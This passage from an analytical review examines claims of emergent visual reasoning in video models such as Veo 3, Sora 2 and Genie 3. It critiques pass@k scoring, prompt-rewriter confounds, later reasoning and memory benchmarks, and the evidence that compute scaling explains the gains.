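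Repeated attempts also help a model that is only guessing. The pictures for object extraction contain one to nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine. Ten guesses give a 69% chance of being right at least once, so Veo 2's 63% is no better than chance. Veo 3's 93% is clearly above chance, but Wiedemer and colleagues note that a perfect model should easily reach 100% on such a simple task.

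Whether pass@10 is a fair measure depends on the use. A program can check ten maze videos and keep one that works. But someone who wants a photograph segmented usually can't tell which of ten results is best, so they should expect a result of closer to average quality.

### Analogies below chance

The analogy test comes from KiVA, a benchmark modelled on puzzles for children. Three corners of a picture contain objects, and the model has to generate the object in the fourth. If a toy in the top row turns from green to red, for example, the toy in the bottom row should do the same. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked which of three possible answers the generated object most resembled. In a pilot check on 25 examples of each type, its choices matched the researchers' more than 88% of the time.

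Veo 3 did well when the change was in colour or size. On reflection and rotation, both Veo 3 and Veo 2 scored below the one-third expected from guessing, and Veo 3 did slightly worse than Veo 2 on rotation.

A score below chance usually means that a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. To check for this, Wiedemer and colleagues took a majority vote over up to ten attempts. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, but it made the scores on reflection and rotation worse. The researchers found that Veo 2 tended to copy the object, while Veo 3 reflected or rotated it, but not in the way the example showed. Veo 3 arguably came closer to what the task required, but it didn't get more answers right.

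Pass@10 would have hidden all this, because ten random guesses among three answers include the right one 98% of the time.

### Chain-of-frames

Wiedemer and colleagues compare how Veo 3 handles the reasoning tasks to chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They propose that a video model can work through a visual problem in a similar way, one change at a time, and call this chain-of-frames. In a maze video, each frame moves the circle a little further along the path, so the clip shows the steps of the solution as well as the answer.

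A language model completes each word before it starts the next, so later steps can build on earlier ones. *Memento* (2026) points out that a standard video diffusion model instead works on the whole clip at once, so no frame is finished before the others. Google describes Veo as a diffusion model of this general kind. The frames that show the circle reaching the goal may therefore be generated at the same time as those that show its first move.

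*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) found that diffusion models reason mainly over the denoising steps. Early steps locate the relevant objects, and the middle steps mostly determine the outcome. The models could also correct mistakes along the way. The paper calls this process chain-of-steps and presents it as an alternative to chain-of-frames.

If that account is also right for Veo 3, generating a longer video would not necessarily let the model do more reasoning, the way a longer chain of thought does for a language model. Models that do generate frames in order may be different. *ViDecide* (2026) compared ways of generating solutions to multi-step puzzles, and generating frames in order did best on every benchmark. But those models had been trained on puzzles, so the result doesn't explain how Veo 3 solved mazes without such training. Chain-of-frames is still a useful name for what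 a viewer sees in the clips, even if the model didn't work out the solution in that order.

### Answers from the prompt rewriter

The language model that rewrote the prompts probably solved the Sudoku puzzles, and it may have supplied other answers too. The researchers treated the rewriter and Veo 3 as a single system, so some results may reflect the language model's reasoning and Veo 3's ability to illustrate it.

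To test this, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the starting pictures for three key tasks: mazes, symmetry and steering a robot to a blue area. Gemini could not reliably solve any of them. On mazes shown as pictures, it scored 16% for 5 × 5 grids, 8% for 7 × 7 and zero for 9 × 9, while Veo 3 scored 78%, 38% and 12%. Gemini's difficulty was largely in reading the pictures, as its scores rose to 92%, 72% and 8% when the researchers gave it the same kinds of maze as text.

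The control makes it unlikely that the rewriter solved most of the mazes, but it does not rule out some help. The comparison is fair only if Gemini and Veo 3 get the same number of attempts. A language model with a 16% chance of solving each 5 × 5 maze per attempt would solve 83% of them at least once in ten attempts. The 9 × 9 mazes are better evidence because Gemini solved none of them from the picture and Veo 3 solved 12%, although that is only six mazes out of 50.

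A rewriter can also help without solving the task itself, for instance by describing it in words that suit the video model. But according to Google Cloud's *Turn the prompt rewriter off*, Veo's rewriter may add camera movements and sound effects, which could interfere with a task like solving a maze. The researchers' prompts often asked for a static camera, but the rewriter may still have caused some of Veo 3's failures.

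The obvious test would have been to turn the rewriter off, but Google Cloud's instructions offered that option only for Veo 2. According to the instructions, the service returns the rewritten text only when the original prompt is shorter than 30 words. The maze prompt is much longer, but the symmetry and robot prompts are short enough. If the rule also applied to Veo 3, publishing the rewritten symmetry and robot prompts would have shown whether they contained answers.

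*Wan vs Sora vs Veo 3*, a later informal comparison, tried many of the original study's prompts on Wan 2.2 and Sora 2. All three models did impressively on perception, modeling and manipulation, but Veo 3 was ahead on reasoning. The comparison did not establish whether the video model or the prompt rewriter was responsible for that lead. It also used fewer attempts than the original study, and shorter clips for Veo's competitors. For seven tasks, *VGI-Bench* (2026) wrote a correct step-by-step solution into the prompt. This measures how much a rewriter that knew every answer could help, since the video model still has to draw the solution without breaking the rules.

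### How much the wording matters

Wiedemer and colleagues also tested ten prompts for having Veo 3 complete a symmetrical pattern. The best results came from asking it to "instantly reflect this pattern along the central, vertical axis" without changing the existing half. Veo 3 then completed 48% of the shapes and 68% of the random patterns correctly in a single attempt. The worst prompt for shapes, which described a time-lapse of a professional pixel artist at work, had a success rate of 8%. The worst for random patterns, a request for a "smooth, realistic animation completing the pattern", had a success rate of 4%.

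Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which fails a grid for a single wrong cell. On the random patterns, the average number of wrong cells rose from 7 with the best wording to 21 with the worst. If all the errors were in the right half, the share of that half's 80 cells coloured correctly fell from 91% to 74%, a much smaller drop than the one in the pass rate. The scoring rule may also have enlarged the difference between Veo 2 and Veo 3. Veo 2 scored zero on the random patterns, but some of its grids could have been mostly right.

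The researchers recommend that prompts state clearly what must not change, because Veo tends to make scenes lively. Including something harmless that can move, such as a spinning colour wheel in a corner, helps keep the rest of the picture unchanged. A prompt can also ask for a glowing dot to appear when the task is complete, which marks the frame that contains the answer. Realistic scenes may work better than abstract diagrams. The green background that helped with segmentation may also have worked by making the task look more like familiar footage.

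The prompt wording complicates the comparison between the two models. The main results come from what the researchers call "carefully chosen prompts", and the test of ten wordings used only Veo 3. Both models then received the same prompt. If the researchers chose prompts mainly for how well they worked on Veo 3, Veo 2 might have solved more mazes or patterns with instructions that suited it better. Better wording probably could not close a gap as large as 0% against 100%, but it might close some of the smaller ones.

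### When a score is a lower bound

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that the scores they report are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. A maze can appear as a black-and-white grid, a Pac-Man game or an apartment seen from above, and the solution can be a moving object or a glowing line. They tried only a few of the possibilities, and another picture or instruction might work better, so a low score may be due to the prompt rather than the model. They apply this reasoning to the failures too, including the couch and a pair of robot arms that could not fold a T-shirt.

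The argument is sound if "ability" means the best result the whole system could achieve with any prompt. A low score with one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In the symmetry test, a tester who used only the worst wording would have measured 4% on random patterns and might have concluded that Veo 3 did not understand symmetry.

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine and come from the thing the tester wants to measure. The Sudoku result is not a lower bound on the video model's ability if the rewriter found the answers. The 88% for shapes is not a lower bound on how often a user would get a correct final frame from a single video, because it relies on ten attempts and a choice of the best frame. And when a researcher tries ten prompts on 25 pictures and keeps the best prompt, its score will tend to slightly overstate how well it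 would do on new pictures.

The argument also can't support the claim that Veo 3 is much more capable than Veo 2, because it applies to both. If Veo 2 can solve at least 14% of the small mazes and Veo 3 at least 78%, the difference in their underlying abilities could still be anywhere from large to zero. To compare abilities, the researchers would have to look equally hard for good prompts for each model. The argument would also make it impossible to show that any model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try. A more useful standard is to test a fixed number of wordings per model, say 20, on a separate set of pictures and report the best result.

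### Whether scale explains the improvement

Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3 in May 2025. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the "massive and consistent" improvement between them as a sign that video models will become general-purpose tools for vision, as large language models did for text. They attribute the rise of language models to large-scale training on web data and note that video models are now trained the same way. More training compute could explain Veo 3's abilities, but the improvement over Veo 2 does not establish that it does.

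The published information doesn't support that conclusion. Google's *Veo*, the technical report on Veo 3, gives no figures for compute, parameters or training data, and neither does the report on Veo 2. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) names the type of chip but not how many Google used or for how long. Veo 3 may have used about the same amount of compute as Veo 2, or ten times as much.

At least one thing besides compute changed between Veo 2 and Veo 3. Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* lists video and images as training data, and Veo 3's adds audio. Veo 3 also learned to remove noise from pictures and sound together. Sound might help a model learn when objects collide, though it is hard to see how it would help with mazes. Google used several Gemini models to write the training captions for both systems, and if Veo 3's captions were better, they could have made it better at following instructions.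 The prompt rewriter may also have changed.

Better instruction-following could explain much of Veo 3's improvement over Veo 2. To pass the maze test, a model must keep the camera still, leave the walls and the goal alone, and never let the circle touch black, as the prompt specifies. To pass the symmetry test, it must not alter the existing half of the pattern. Veo 2 might have failed some of these tests because it couldn't keep a picture still, even if it was no worse at finding a path. Because one illegal change fails the whole attempt, the scores don't distinguish failures to keep the picture still from failures to find a path.

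The paper's "scaling results" concern the number of attempts per problem, not training compute. Wiedemer and colleagues found that pass@10 was consistently higher than pass@1, with no sign of a plateau, and they expect that generating many videos and selecting the good ones will improve results further. This is plausible where a program can check the answers. But pass@k can never fall as k rises, so the increase is not evidence about the model.

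Two models would be weak evidence of a trend even if Google published their compute. The mazes, symmetry patterns and analogies would suit a better experiment because programs can easily score them in large numbers. Google could run them on smaller versions of Veo 3 trained on the same data, without the rewriter. Wiedemer and colleagues have since become slightly more cautious about the overall trend. In their 2026 abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, they write that video models "may be" on a path to becoming general vision models, whereas in the 2025 version they wrote "are".

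## Later benchmarks of reasoning in video models

Within weeks, other research groups began testing Google DeepMind's claims about Veo 3. They broadly confirmed that video models can do simple visual tasks nobody trained them for. But success rates fell when a task took many steps, and fell further when the scorer checked the whole video instead of one frame. Some groups trained video models on huge sets of puzzles, which raised scores a lot on the kinds of puzzle in the training set but much less on other kinds.

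### A wider range of tasks

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, including path-following, geometry, physics, charts, counting and medical images. Five experts picked most of the cases from existing tests of visual reasoning and turned each question into an instruction for a video. For example, Veo 3 had to zoom in on a value in a chart instead of naming it.

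Veo 3 could focus on a clearly visible object, follow a short path, and carry out one simple fold or a small rotation. It failed when the object was tiny or surrounded by clutter, the path had many branches, or the shape had to be folded in several steps. It also distorted medical images when zooming in on them. Guo, Chen and colleagues concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as standalone reasoners.

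The later study doesn't really contradict the original one. Wiedemer and colleagues had also seen Veo 3 struggle with larger mazes, and they counted any success as a sign of ability. The later study tested whether a user could depend on the model, which is a much stricter standard.

The researchers then turned their cases into MME-CoF, a benchmark of 59 prompts, and tested six models on it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each video from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, followed by the more expensive Sora 2 Pro with 1.66. Two versions of Veo 3 scored 1.45 and 1.44, ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 Pro scored 1.41, and an old version of Kling scored 0.64.

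Even these low averages overstate how well the models follow instructions, because only one of the five criteria measures that. The others measure qualities such as a steady picture. For following instructions, Sora 2 scored 0.59 and Veo 3 at most 0.56. Kling scored only 0.01, although it had the best score for visual stability, 2.43. No category has more than seven prompts, so a result such as Sora 2's large lead over Veo 3 on medical images is weak evidence of a real difference.

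### Scoring only the last frame

*V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) relies less on an AI judge. It contains 326 problems, each with a known correct final picture. For some tasks, a program compares the last frame of the video with that picture, pixel by pixel or cell by cell. For others, Gemini reads off or checks the answer. These pass-or-fail decisions matched those of human examiners 97% of the time. A model passes a problem if at least one of its five attempts succeeds (pass@5).

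| Model | Structured problems | Spatial tasks | Patterns | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 72.0% | 36.8% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 43.9% |
| Hailuo-02 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 37.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 26.3% | 26.5% | 10.9% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Vidu Q2 | 0.6% | 5.9% | 23.6% | 36.7% | 16.7% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro | 5.1% | 13.2% | 3.6% | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Seedance 1.0 Lite | 0.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 10.7% |

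The structured problems are arithmetic, predicting the output of computer code, Sudoku and tic-tac-toe. The physics column covers only 30 problems, and Veo 3.1 leads Sora 2 there by two. The scores allow five attempts per problem, so Sora 2's average of 44% could reflect a success rate of only about 12% per attempt.

Many failures had little to do with reasoning. The puzzles use plain black or white backgrounds, which some models treated as unfinished pictures. Seedance, for example, added decorations when it had to mirror a pattern. Luo and colleagues suspect that training on rich, realistic footage causes this.

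They also tested whether longer clips lead to better answers, as chain-of-frames reasoning would imply. Doubling the length of Sora 2's clips did not consistently improve its answers, and sometimes unrelated objects appeared in the final frame. These results come from a handful of examples, but they fit the rival idea of chain-of-steps reasoning.

Luo and colleagues themselves noticed that a video can score well on its last frame even when earlier steps are wrong. In one clip, a mouse reaches the cheese at the end of a maze by walking through walls. In another, the balls of a Newton's cradle end up in the right places although the motion never passes from one ball to the next. They therefore favoured tasks in which any wrong step should also make the last frame wrong.

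### Right answers by illegal steps

*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often video models reach a correct ending through a faulty process. The team took 50 problems from existing benchmarks and generated one video of each with Veo 3.1 and one with Sora 2. Veo 3.1 solved 66% of the problems when judged by the last frame, but 30% when judged by the whole video. For Sora 2, the figures were 70% and 24%. The team picked problems in which the process matters, so the gap would probably be smaller on a more typical selection.

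A larger follow-up benchmark has 309 problems, including mazes, chess, rolling dice, physics experiments and written questions. The language model GPT-5 grades each video by checking one frame per second. A video passes if at least one of these frames shows the goal reached and none breaks the rules of the task.

| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.3% |
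| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 20.3% |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6% | 18.6% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 41.1% | 9.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 27.5% | 8.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.6% | 7.7% |

Even the stricter score depends on how many frames per second the judge receives. At one frame per second, the judge can miss an object passing through a wall between two frames. Veo 3.1 scored 20.3% at that rate, 15.4% at two frames per second, and 28.2% at one frame every two seconds.

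Some of the rule-breaking is harmless, though. A checkmate in one move takes a second or two, but the model has to fill a clip of fixed length and often keeps changing the board after the correct move. Such a clip fails, even though a user could cut off the extra footage. Models also did somewhat better when the prompt spelled out the rules. Veo 3.1's score on mazes, chess, Sudoku and tic-tac-toe rose from 20% to 31%, although its overall score rose only to 22.7%.

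These findings affect some of the original Veo 3 results more than others. The maze scores remain valid because they already excluded any attempt in which the circle crossed a wall. The scores for symmetry, analogies and lining up animals were based on a single frame, so they show that Veo 3 can produce the right picture but not that it got there by valid steps. The steps hardly matter for a task like completing a pattern, but they would matter for a robot that has to copy the movement in the video.

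*VGI-Bench* found that models very rarely fix their mistakes as they remove the noise, although *Demystifying Video Reasoning* had reported that they sometimes do. Its researchers decoded the half-finished videos of four open models at several steps. Between any two of these steps, fewer than 1% of the videos changed from a wrong solution to a correct one. Many more switched from one wrong solution to another, with 23% doing so between the 4th and 10th steps and 25% between the 10th and 20th.

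### Sora 2 on written questions

Sora 2 came first in both *V-ReasonBench* and *VIPER*, largely because of its results on tasks with text and numbers. In the written part of *VIPER*, the picture shows a whiteboard with a question from a mathematics or knowledge test, and the model has to generate a video in which the solution appears step by step. Sora 2 passed 58.3% of these tests on the first attempt, and 95% at least once in eight attempts. On the first attempt, Veo 3.1 passed 13.3% and the other four models passed none.

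The overall *VIPER* score is the average of six categories. Leaving out the written questions drops Sora 2 from first place to third (16.3%), behind Wan 2.6 (22.3%) and Veo 3.1 (21.7%). Similarly, without the structured problems in *V-ReasonBench*, Sora 2 and Hailuo-02 are practically tied at 34%.

Li and colleagues take the result as a sign of Sora 2's robust text rendering and reasoning. Text rendering certainly contributed, since most of the other models produced garbled writing. But the reasoning may have come from the prompt rewriter, as it probably did for Veo 3's Sudoku solutions. The sample prompts in *VIPER* contain the full text of the question, and language models are good at these questions, so a rewriter could solve the problem and give Sora 2 the solution to write out.

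The arithmetic problems in *V-ReasonBench* are slightly better evidence, because the prompt is only an instruction to complete the problems in the picture, and a rewriter would need to see the picture to help. Until someone runs the same questions without the rewriter, Sora 2's score on them is weak evidence of what a network learns from video.

### Training on a million puzzles

The benchmarks so far test abilities that arrived without special training. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (VBVR, 2026) made it possible to study abilities that are trained directly. More than 50 researchers and engineers wrote programs that generate 150 types of puzzle, each with a video of the correct solution. They produced a million training clips from 100 of these types. The accompanying benchmark has 500 puzzles, half from types in the training set and half from types held out of it.

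A program scores each video from 0 to 1, with partial credit. In one puzzle, a dot has to collect a key and take it to the door of the same colour. Moving through the maze earns 30% of the marks, collecting the key 35%, reaching the door 25% and doing these steps in the right order 10%. Humans scored 0.974. Sora 2 led the commercial models with 0.546, ahead of Veo 3.1 with 0.480, and the open model Wan 2.2 scored 0.371. Because of the partial credit, Sora 2's score doesn't mean it solved 55% of the puzzles.

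The researchers then trained Wan 2.2 further on growing numbers of puzzle clips:

| Training clips | Score on trained types | Score on held-out types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 50,000 | 0.576 | 0.522 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |

Both scores level off at about 200,000 clips, far below the human level. Each run used each of its clips once, so the compute for this extra training grew in proportion to the data. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 clips took 2.5 times the compute and raised neither score. A gap of about 0.15 remained between trained and held-out types.

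*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* suggests that the plateau reflects fundamental limits of current video architectures, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The training used LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. Every run also used the same learning rate. The plateau may instead reflect how much those added parameters can learn from 100 types of puzzle. Training the whole network, or a larger one, might have given a different curve.

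Before the training, Wan 2.2 often changed the background or the objects when it was supposed to be solving the puzzle. Afterwards it mostly left them alone. In one held-out puzzle, where the task is to delete a marked symbol, the trained model deleted only that symbol, while Sora 2 deleted it and then rearranged the others. The trained model's videos also contained less movement, and their movement score on a general test of video quality was 0.41, down from 0.53 before the training.

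The researchers call this "controllability before reasoning", and it may explain why about two-thirds of the improvement on held-out types came from the first 50,000 clips. Learning to leave the rest of the picture unchanged helps with nearly any puzzle and probably doesn't take many examples. The idea also fits the suspicion that Veo 3 beat Veo 2 partly by following instructions better.

### How far the training carries over

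A follow-up, *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), expanded the set to 300 types of puzzle, many of them harder, and trained nine open models on 1.25 million examples from 250 types. Some of the models generate video, some single images, and some alternate between text and images. Their scores rose by an average of 0.401 on trained types and 0.179 on held-out types. The best video model, again based on Wan 2.2, scored 0.808 on trained types and 0.532 on held-out types.

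The older VBVR version of Wan 2.2 scored 0.486 on the new benchmark's held-out puzzles. The new version, trained on two and a half times as many types of puzzle and at least two and a half times as many clips, scored about 0.05 higher. The greater variety is the likelier cause, since adding more clips of the same types had stopped helping after 200,000. Kang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their work with simulated objects.

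The held-out puzzles still resemble the training puzzles, because the same kind of program generates both. *VGI-Bench* is a tougher test of transfer, since it uses realistic pictures of things like toy cars in mazes and objects on tables. Its researchers tested three models before and after VBVR training and grouped the tasks by how much their structure overlaps with the training puzzles:

| Model | Large overlap | Some overlap | No overlap |
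|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan 2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

The skills carried over from abstract drawings to realistic scenes mainly when the task was familiar. On tasks that didn't overlap with the training tasks, the gains were small, and Wan 2.1 got slightly worse. Even Wan 2.2's score fell from 37.0 to 25.8 on tasks that depend on the order of events. On untying a knot, its success rate hardly changed but it broke far fewer rules, which again looks like better control rather than a new ability.

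A high score from a model trained on puzzles is weak evidence for the emergence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe. A model that solves a maze after this training was trained on thousands of solved mazes. Its success on types of puzzle it wasn't trained on is closer to an untargeted ability, but the developers were still training for visual reasoning in general. Anyone comparing models needs to know which of them have had this training. That is usually clear for open models but not for commercial ones, whose developers may well have added solved puzzles to the training data since the Veo 3 study appeared.

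In the *VBVR-Pro* results, the larger version of Wan 2.2 scored higher than the smaller one both before and after training on puzzles. The version with 5 billion parameters rose from 0.094 to 0.470, and the one that uses 14 billion at a time rose from 0.182 to 0.670. But Wan 2.1, which also has 14 billion parameters, scored only 0.100 before this training, so size alone doesn't explain the differences in untrained ability.

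### Which abilities held up, and which have improved

The abilities at the bottom of Google DeepMind's four levels, such as tracing edges or separating an object from its background, have held up so far, mostly because they have faced few new tests. *VGI-Bench*, for instance, leaves out tasks that only require recognising or locating something. The one partial check, in MME-CoF, found Veo 3 good at picking out clearly visible objects.

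Multi-step reasoning shrank the most. *VGI-Bench*, which includes some of the newest models, shows by how much. It has 810 problems across 27 types of task, but the researchers used only half of the problems to save costs. Gemini 3 Flash rates how far the video gets towards the goal (0, ½ or 1) and counts violations of each rule. A rule broken x times earns 1/(x + 1) points, and the final score is the progress rating multiplied by the average points per rule. A video that reaches the goal but breaks one of five rules once gets 1 × (4 + ½)/5 = 0.9. The strict version of the score counts the same video as a failure.

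| Model | VBVR | *VBVR-Pro* | *VGI-Bench*, partial credit | *VGI-Bench*, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | – | 0.499 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 | – | – | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | – | 0.392 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
| Sora 2 | 0.546 | – | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Wan 2.7 | – | – | 35.7 | 7.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.480 | 0.309 | 32.0 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.371 | 0.182 | 21.6 | 2.3% |
| Humans | 0.974 | – | – | 97.1% |

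The human score of 97.1% isn't quite comparable to the models' scores, because people could draw their answer on the picture or explain it aloud, which is much easier than generating a flawless video. The researchers kept only tasks that, in a trial run, at least one model solved and at least one failed, so the scores don't measure what share of everyday visual problems a model can handle.

The judge is another source of error. When people preferred one of two videos, the *VGI-Bench* judge agreed with them 73% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that AI judges often overlook a wrong colour or a changed shape. When a judge rescored the same videos under the same settings, the score changed for 55% to 93% of them, depending on the judge, though usually not by much. Small differences between models in *VGI-Bench*, *VIPER* or MME-CoF are therefore not very reliable. Large differences probably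 are, because Seedance 2.0 also scores highest among video models without puzzle training in *VBVR-Pro*, which uses fixed rules instead of a judge.

The newest models have improved. On *VGI-Bench*, Seedance 2.0 scores about twice as high as Veo 3.1 on rule-based puzzles (44.6 against 22.4) and on tasks about how a scene changes over time (45.3 against 22.3). Its lead is smaller on handling objects (56.0 against 42.5), where Veo 3.1 was already fairly good. MiniMax-H3, listed in the benchmark as open source, scores even higher on the puzzles, at 50.6. Wan's score rose from 21.6 to 35.7 between versions 2.2 and 2.7. As with Veo 2 and Veo 3, these comparisons of finished products can't isolate the effect of compute.

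It is also unclear how much of this progress depends on video. In *VBVR-Pro*, two commercial image models, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0 Pro, scored 0.564 and 0.557, higher than any video model without puzzle training. The image models had an easier job in some respects, since many tasks require only one final picture or a few key frames. After training, video had an advantage, especially on held-out puzzles that involve moving or rotating things. In November, *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, on the same 500 puzzles and found that they were stronger visual reasoners than the video models.

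## Developer reports from Genie, Atlas and MAGI-2

The companies that train video models are well placed to isolate the effect of compute, because they have the smaller models and know what changed between versions. Three have made relevant claims since Sora. In August 2025, Google DeepMind said that Genie 3's worlds stay consistent without a built-in 3D model, and called this emergent. In September 2026, World Labs said that its Atlas model improves with training compute. In November 2026, Sand.ai reported that a much larger version of its MAGI-2 model showed behaviours it had not been explicitly trained for. Sand.ai's figures imply that this version used roughly 14 times as much training compute.

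### Looking away and back in Genie 3

Genie 3 is a world model. The user describes a place in words and then moves through it while the model generates the view at 720p resolution and 24 frames per second. According to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*, it can do this for several minutes, compared with 10 to 20 seconds for its predecessor, Genie 2. The report adds that the worlds stay consistent because the model remembers what it has generated, and that DeepMind's researchers say they didn't explicitly program this ability. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind's Genie 3* quotes the company describing it as "emergent".

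Suppose a user sees a red chair, turns to face the opposite wall, and turns back ten seconds later. Genie 3 generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's movements, without a stored 3D model of the chair. It therefore has to infer that the camera is facing the chair again, find the chair in the earlier frames, and redraw it from the new angle. Training rewards this because a chair in real footage is usually still there when the camera returns.

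Other methods store the geometry explicitly. The program keeps the chair as a mesh of triangles, or as a cloud of small coloured blobs (Gaussian splatting), and calculates every view from that, so the chair will still be there however long the user looks away. But stored geometry doesn't change by itself, so someone has to add rules for how a ball rolls or a candle burns down. Google explains in *Ask a Techspert* that its model simulates such changes itself, without a game engine. If the user bumps into a ball, it starts rolling.

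How much of the consistency is emergent depends on what DeepMind built in. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the model can draw on details from up to a minute earlier. With the compression that Wan uses, a minute of 720p video at 24 frames per second comes to about 1.3 million tokens. Whatever compression DeepMind uses, giving a model access to that much history in real time takes deliberate engineering, not just a longer training run. The network's skill at using that history may be emergent.

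Google DeepMind's (2024) announcement of Genie 2 already had a section on "emergent capabilities". Genie 2 could accurately rebuild part of a scene that the user had left, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, while Decart's Oasis, an earlier model that imitates Minecraft, had trouble retaining the layout of its levels. Engadget found the step from Genie 2 to Genie 3 more modest than the one before. This looks more like an ability that improved over several versions than one that suddenly appeared at some level of compute. DeepMind hasn't said how much compute it used to train either version, and Whitwam (2025) noted in *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* that the company gave no specifics on the processing power needed to run Genie 3.

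With a one-minute memory, it is also unclear how a world can stay consistent for several minutes. If the model keeps only the recent frames, a user who returns to the chair after 90 seconds will see whatever the model predicts is likely to be there. Glancing at the chair every 40 seconds gives the model a recent view to copy, but each new view is copied from the previous copy, so small errors can add up.

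The public had little chance to test this at first. Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the US on 29 January 2026, through a prototype described in *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026). According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds*, each generated world lasted at most 60 seconds, about as long as the model's memory, so subscribers could check whether the model used its memory well but not what happened when it ran out.

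### Memory tests on other world models

When Genie 3 came out, researchers had few standard tests for this kind of memory. *MemoBench* (Chen et al., 2026) compares its benchmark with several earlier ones, including VBench 2.0 and WorldScore, and finds none that explicitly tested memory by making objects disappear and reappear. Several such tests came out in 2026. They mostly cover models that researchers can run themselves, so they show what is typical of the field rather than how good Genie is.

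Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MBench*, tested six models that respond to a user's actions. In their exit-and-reenter test, the camera moves until a chosen object or person is out of view, waits, and then returns along the same path. A model could get a high score for consistency by barely moving the camera, so an AI judge first checks whether the object really left and came back. The final M-Score combines C, the share of tests in which this happened, with R, the average consistency in those tests:

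M = 2 × R × C / (R + C)

For example, a model with a consistency of 0.9 that completes the camera movement in 40% of tests scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 / 1.3 ≈ 0.55, or 55 out of 100. A low M-Score can therefore mean poor memory or poor control of the camera.

| Model | Layout of the scene | Identity of people | Change while out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 83.9 | 52.5 | 49.5 |
| Infinite-World | 74.0 | 23.1 | 48.0 |
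| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 62.0 | 42.4 | 37.5 |
| Yume-1.5 | 51.9 | 17.4 | 97.9 |
| Lingbot-World | 22.1 | 11.6 | 96.0 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 14.8 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

The layout score measures whether points in frames from similar camera positions line up as the geometry requires. The last column measures whether an event, such as a physical process described in the prompt, continued while the camera was pointing elsewhere. The three models with the best layout scores did poorly on these events, while the two that did very well on events were much worse at keeping the layout. A model can keep a room consistent by treating it as a still image, but then nothing in the room changes while the user looks away.

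In *WorldMemBench*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same tension in a larger set of nine models. HY-WorldPlay led on all seven measures of static memory but started only 31.7% of the events it was supposed to show. The benchmark also moves the camera away and returns it up to three times, comparing the view after each return with the original. Memory got worse with each return, even when the researchers counted only returns that put the camera in the right place. So a short demonstration, which can show only a single successful look away and back, overstates how stable a world is.

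Zhou and colleagues also kept one model and its settings fixed and changed only which earlier frames it could use. Without extra training, a mix of recent frames and older frames showing the relevant part of the scene gave better results on most memory measures than the other choices, and ran faster than using the whole history. Zhang and colleagues describe a shift in the field from letting consistency "emerge implicitly from data" to designing memory deliberately, for instance with a separate store that the model searches by camera position. If DeepMind improved Genie's memory in a similar way, the gain from Genie 2 to Genie 3 could be due as much to design as to compute.

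### What Genie 4 adds

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model generates sound and talking characters along with the picture, and has more realistic physics than Genie 3. Users can change the weather or add a character while the world is running. Only selected testers have access, so outsiders can't yet run the memory tests on it.

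The more important change for the question of emergence is that Genie 4 works with several Gemini models. Google DeepMind explains on its product page, *Genie 4*, that one of them anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, while others supply the "complex reasoning" that helps keep it coherent. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes these other models as planners that keep the simulation from drifting or contradicting itself, and reports that longer sessions still contain visible errors.

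This arrangement could help with the events that models handled poorly on MBench. If a user puts a kettle on the stove and leaves the kitchen, a language model can keep track of the time and prompt the video model to show steam when the user returns. But then the video model doesn't need to have learned that the water would boil. Veo 3's prompt rewriter raises the same problem, but here Gemini can keep helping throughout the session.

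### Atlas and an unquantified trend

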